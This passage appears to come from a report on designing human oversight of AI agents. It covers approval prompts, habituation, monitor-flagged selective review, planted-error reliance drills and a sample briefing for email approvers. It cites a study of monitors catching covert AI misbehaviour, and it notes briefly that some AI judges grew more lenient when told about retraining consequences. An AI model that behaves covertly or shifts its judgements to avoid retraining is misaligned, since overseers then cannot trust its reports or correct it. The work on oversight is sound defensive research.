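The screen can also prompt for the check at the moment of approval. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that anyone can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box. Jarmak recommends asking about the particular action instead, such as which access rule changed and what evidence shows that it still blocks the people it should. For the invoice file, the question could be which rows the attachment contains and where they came from.

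This is a mild cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Jarmak describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such steps reduced overreliance among 199 participants, while explanations of the AI's advice did not. The steps were more helpful to people who enjoy thinking hard, and participants liked the most effective ones least. A company that chose the approval screen its staff preferred could therefore pick the least effective one.

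### When to give the warning

A briefing at the start of a job leaves time to explain the stakes, the usual faults and the check, but its effect may fade. In one of the attention experiments described earlier, motivation fell within 18 minutes.

A warning on every request reaches the overseer at the right moment, but people tend to stop reacting to a message they see repeatedly without anything happening (habituation). In Anthropic's vendor test, people refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

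That fall is consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it. The testers may have been tired, and those who reached 50 prompts may have approved quickly from the start. The test also used ordinary approval prompts, and a prompt that described possible harm might hold people's attention for longer. Even so, it would be risky to assume that a warning still works the three-hundredth time someone sees it.

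Many users also avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users never see a warning printed on each prompt, and longer prompts might lead others to turn them off.

Users who keep the prompts approve 97% of them, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in an earlier article. The two figures may cover different users and commands, so they don't establish that people became less careful.

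Warning only about selected requests helps operators find the harmful ones, apart from any effect on attention. Suppose an operator sees 400 requests a day, one of them harmful. A warning on all 400 doesn't help identify it. If software instead marks the 20 most suspicious requests and includes the harmful one 80% of the time, a marked request has a 4% chance of being harmful and an unmarked one about 0.05%, which is a good reason to spend more time on the marked requests.

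"Serious" can also mean that a fault would do a lot of damage, not that one is likely. Operators may be right to refuse an email to an outside company on weaker evidence of a fault than they would need for an edit the user can undo, even if the agent rarely gets either wrong. A label should make clear which meaning is intended, because an operator who takes a warning about damage as evidence of a fault will refuse too often.

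Jarmak describes a study by Kale and colleagues that supports selective review. Sending people only the cases an automated monitor had flagged caught about 15% more misbehaviour than having them oversee everything, with false alarms held at 1%. The study used an artificial test of covert misbehaviour, so the gain in real work could be larger or smaller. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions.

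Operators may neglect the unmarked requests, and in the example the software fails to mark the harmful request on one day in five. The starting briefing should therefore include how often the software misses faults, and operators should still review a random sample of unmarked requests.

Jarmak suggests that a message asking for human judgement should state what is at stake, pose a question the person can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one and explain why the system can't decide. Most of this helps the overseer decide, but the recommendation could cause overreliance, so it would be safer to show it only after the overseer has answered.

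The best combination is probably to brief overseers fully at the start, give them facts about the particular action with every request, and add a warning only when a request differs from the others in some way. No experiment has compared this combination with the alternatives.

### Finding out whether a briefing worked

The hiring experiment suggests that overseers' opinions don't reliably show whether a briefing worked, so the employer needs to test overseers on cases with known answers.

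In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose planting mistakes in the AI's real output to see whether people notice. Their example is an AI that drafts doctors' emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send that draft, the system would block it and explain the mistake.

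Before a drill, an organisation would decide what counts as a mistake that a person should catch, then assess what could go wrong. Afterwards it would correct any harm, explain the result to the person and offer training if needed. Hunter and colleagues recommend starting with a simple warning for people who fail, but if many people fail, the organisation may need to change the system or stop using it. They say drills should never run on live systems where misleading someone is always too dangerous, such as those that control nuclear weapons.

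Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following the AI on a problem the person would solve better alone, so a fair drill needs faults the overseer can find with the time and evidence available. One way to limit the danger of a drill is to change only the text of the prompt, as Anthropic did in its vendor test, so that approving the command never runs it.

Drills count only misses. To find out whether a briefing improved sensitivity, the employer also has to count how many sound cases people refuse.

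Testing a briefing reliably can take weeks. Suppose unbriefed operators catch 35% of planted faults and a good briefing would raise this to 55%. The employer would need about 95 planted faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each operator reviews 400 actions a day and one in a thousand contains a planted fault, ten briefed and ten unbriefed operators would need about five weeks, or longer if they differed greatly in ability.

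Both groups should get the same number of planted faults, at a rate the employer intends to keep. Planting more would give a faster answer, but it would also make faults less rare, which by itself helps people find them. The employer should also compare results from the first days with those from later weeks, in case the benefit fades.

Hunter and colleagues report no trials of their proposal. They acknowledge that constant testing could make staff anxious or lead them to reject good advice, and that some staff might switch to an AI tool that doesn't run drills.

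### Whether to exaggerate or withhold the stakes

One argument for exaggerating the stakes is that people usually adjust their thresholds too little, so overstating the danger could bring them to the right place. Suppose a miss used to be 9 times as bad as a false alarm and is now 99 times as bad. If operators move only halfway to the ideal threshold, the employer would have to claim that a miss is 1,089 times as bad to move them far enough.

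But people differ greatly in how far they adjust. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 20 harmful ones, an operator who took the claim literally would refuse about 890 of the 980 harmless actions, for a total loss of about 890 if one false alarm counts as 1. An operator who heard the truth and adjusted only halfway would lose less, about 800.

Overseers will also notice some exaggerations quickly. If a briefing says that 1 request in 20 is harmful when the true figure is 1 in 400, an operator who reviews 400 requests a day will expect 20 harmful ones and find about one. Exaggerated severity is harder to detect, because serious harm is rare and the operator may never see it.

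How much overseers trust an employer after learning that it exaggerated the stakes probably depends on how it used the exaggeration. An employer's warning, like an agent's claim of urgency, is informative only if it is more likely to be given when the stakes are high than when they are low. Overseers who find out that their employer calls everything critical have good reason to ignore its next warning, even if the emergency is real.

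False feedback, such as that used in the mammogram experiments, has the same problem. An employer who wants people to flag more can say so and give the reason, without falsely telling them they have performed badly.

Withholding facts is easier to defend when they have no bearing on the decision. A rater who judges whether an answer is safe doesn't need to know that low scores will lead the developer to retrain the model. Being told about similar consequences appeared to make some AI judges more lenient. Employers can also choose not to tell staff which requests are drills, as long as staff know that drills take place.

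Hiding the real stakes is much harder to justify. An overseer who doesn't know what a mistake would do can't weigh the two errors properly or make an informed choice about whether to take on the responsibility. An employer that worries about frightening people can leave out graphic detail and still state the harm plainly.

### Protecting the people who review

Faas and colleagues note that overseeing AI for long periods can be monotonous and stressful, and can take experts away from the work they trained for. A briefing about severity could add worry to a dull job. They recommend designing oversight so that people use their skills, have some say in how they work, can talk to colleagues and face tolerable demands.

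Overseers also need the power to act on what they find. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. Telling such a person that a mistake could ruin a client would be unfair and ineffective. If operators have no time to open attachments, the employer should give them fewer requests rather than a stronger warning.

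Time limits may matter most in the worst cases. Jarmak cites a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made pathologists' errors from automation bias more severe but no more frequent. Reviewing software is a different task, but the result is a reason to exempt the most dangerous requests from speed targets.

### A sample briefing

The left column of this table, read from top to bottom, is a briefing for someone who approves an agent's outgoing emails. The figures are placeholders that an employer would replace with its own.

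| Briefing | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|
| "You decide whether the agent may send emails outside the company, and you can refuse any of them." | Faas and colleagues' participants wanted a clear role, and Gaube and colleagues say that overseers need the power to intervene. |
| "Last month, about 1 in 200 of these emails contained data that should have stayed inside." | Vicente and Matute found that warnings about AI errors sometimes reduced overreliance. |
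| "In most of them, the agent had copied raw invoice rows into an ordinary-looking file." | Judgement. Knowing where the AI fails should help more than knowing only that it fails. |
| "A leak exposes our clients' prices, and a needless refusal delays the audit. We treat one leak as 50 times as bad as one needless refusal." | The threshold rule requires both costs. People usually respond in the right direction, but not far enough. |
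| "Before you approve, open the attachment and note what kind of rows it contains." | Reviewers in the invoice study judged better when they saw what an action amounted to. The note is a mild forcing function that nobody has tested in this form. |
| "Do this before you read the agent's reasons for sending the email, even if it says the matter is urgent." | Judgement, based on how persuasive AI can be. |
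| "If you still can't tell, ask the data protection team, who can see the original files." | Judgement. Passing on a case helps only if the next person knows more. |
| "Some requests are tests. We will also ask what you checked in a sample of your approvals and refusals." | Accountability tends to work best when people know about it beforehand. Hunter and colleagues' drills have no trial results. |
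| "If you make the check properly and a leak still gets through, we won't hold it against you." | Judgement, meant to reduce fear of blame. |

With these figures, the employee should refuse an email if the chance that it is faulty is above about 2%. Before the check, an ordinary-looking email has a 0.5% chance of being faulty. If the check is as informative as in the earlier worked example, signs of trouble in the attachment raise that chance to about 4%, so the employee should refuse. A clean attachment lowers it to about 0.1%, so the employee should approve.
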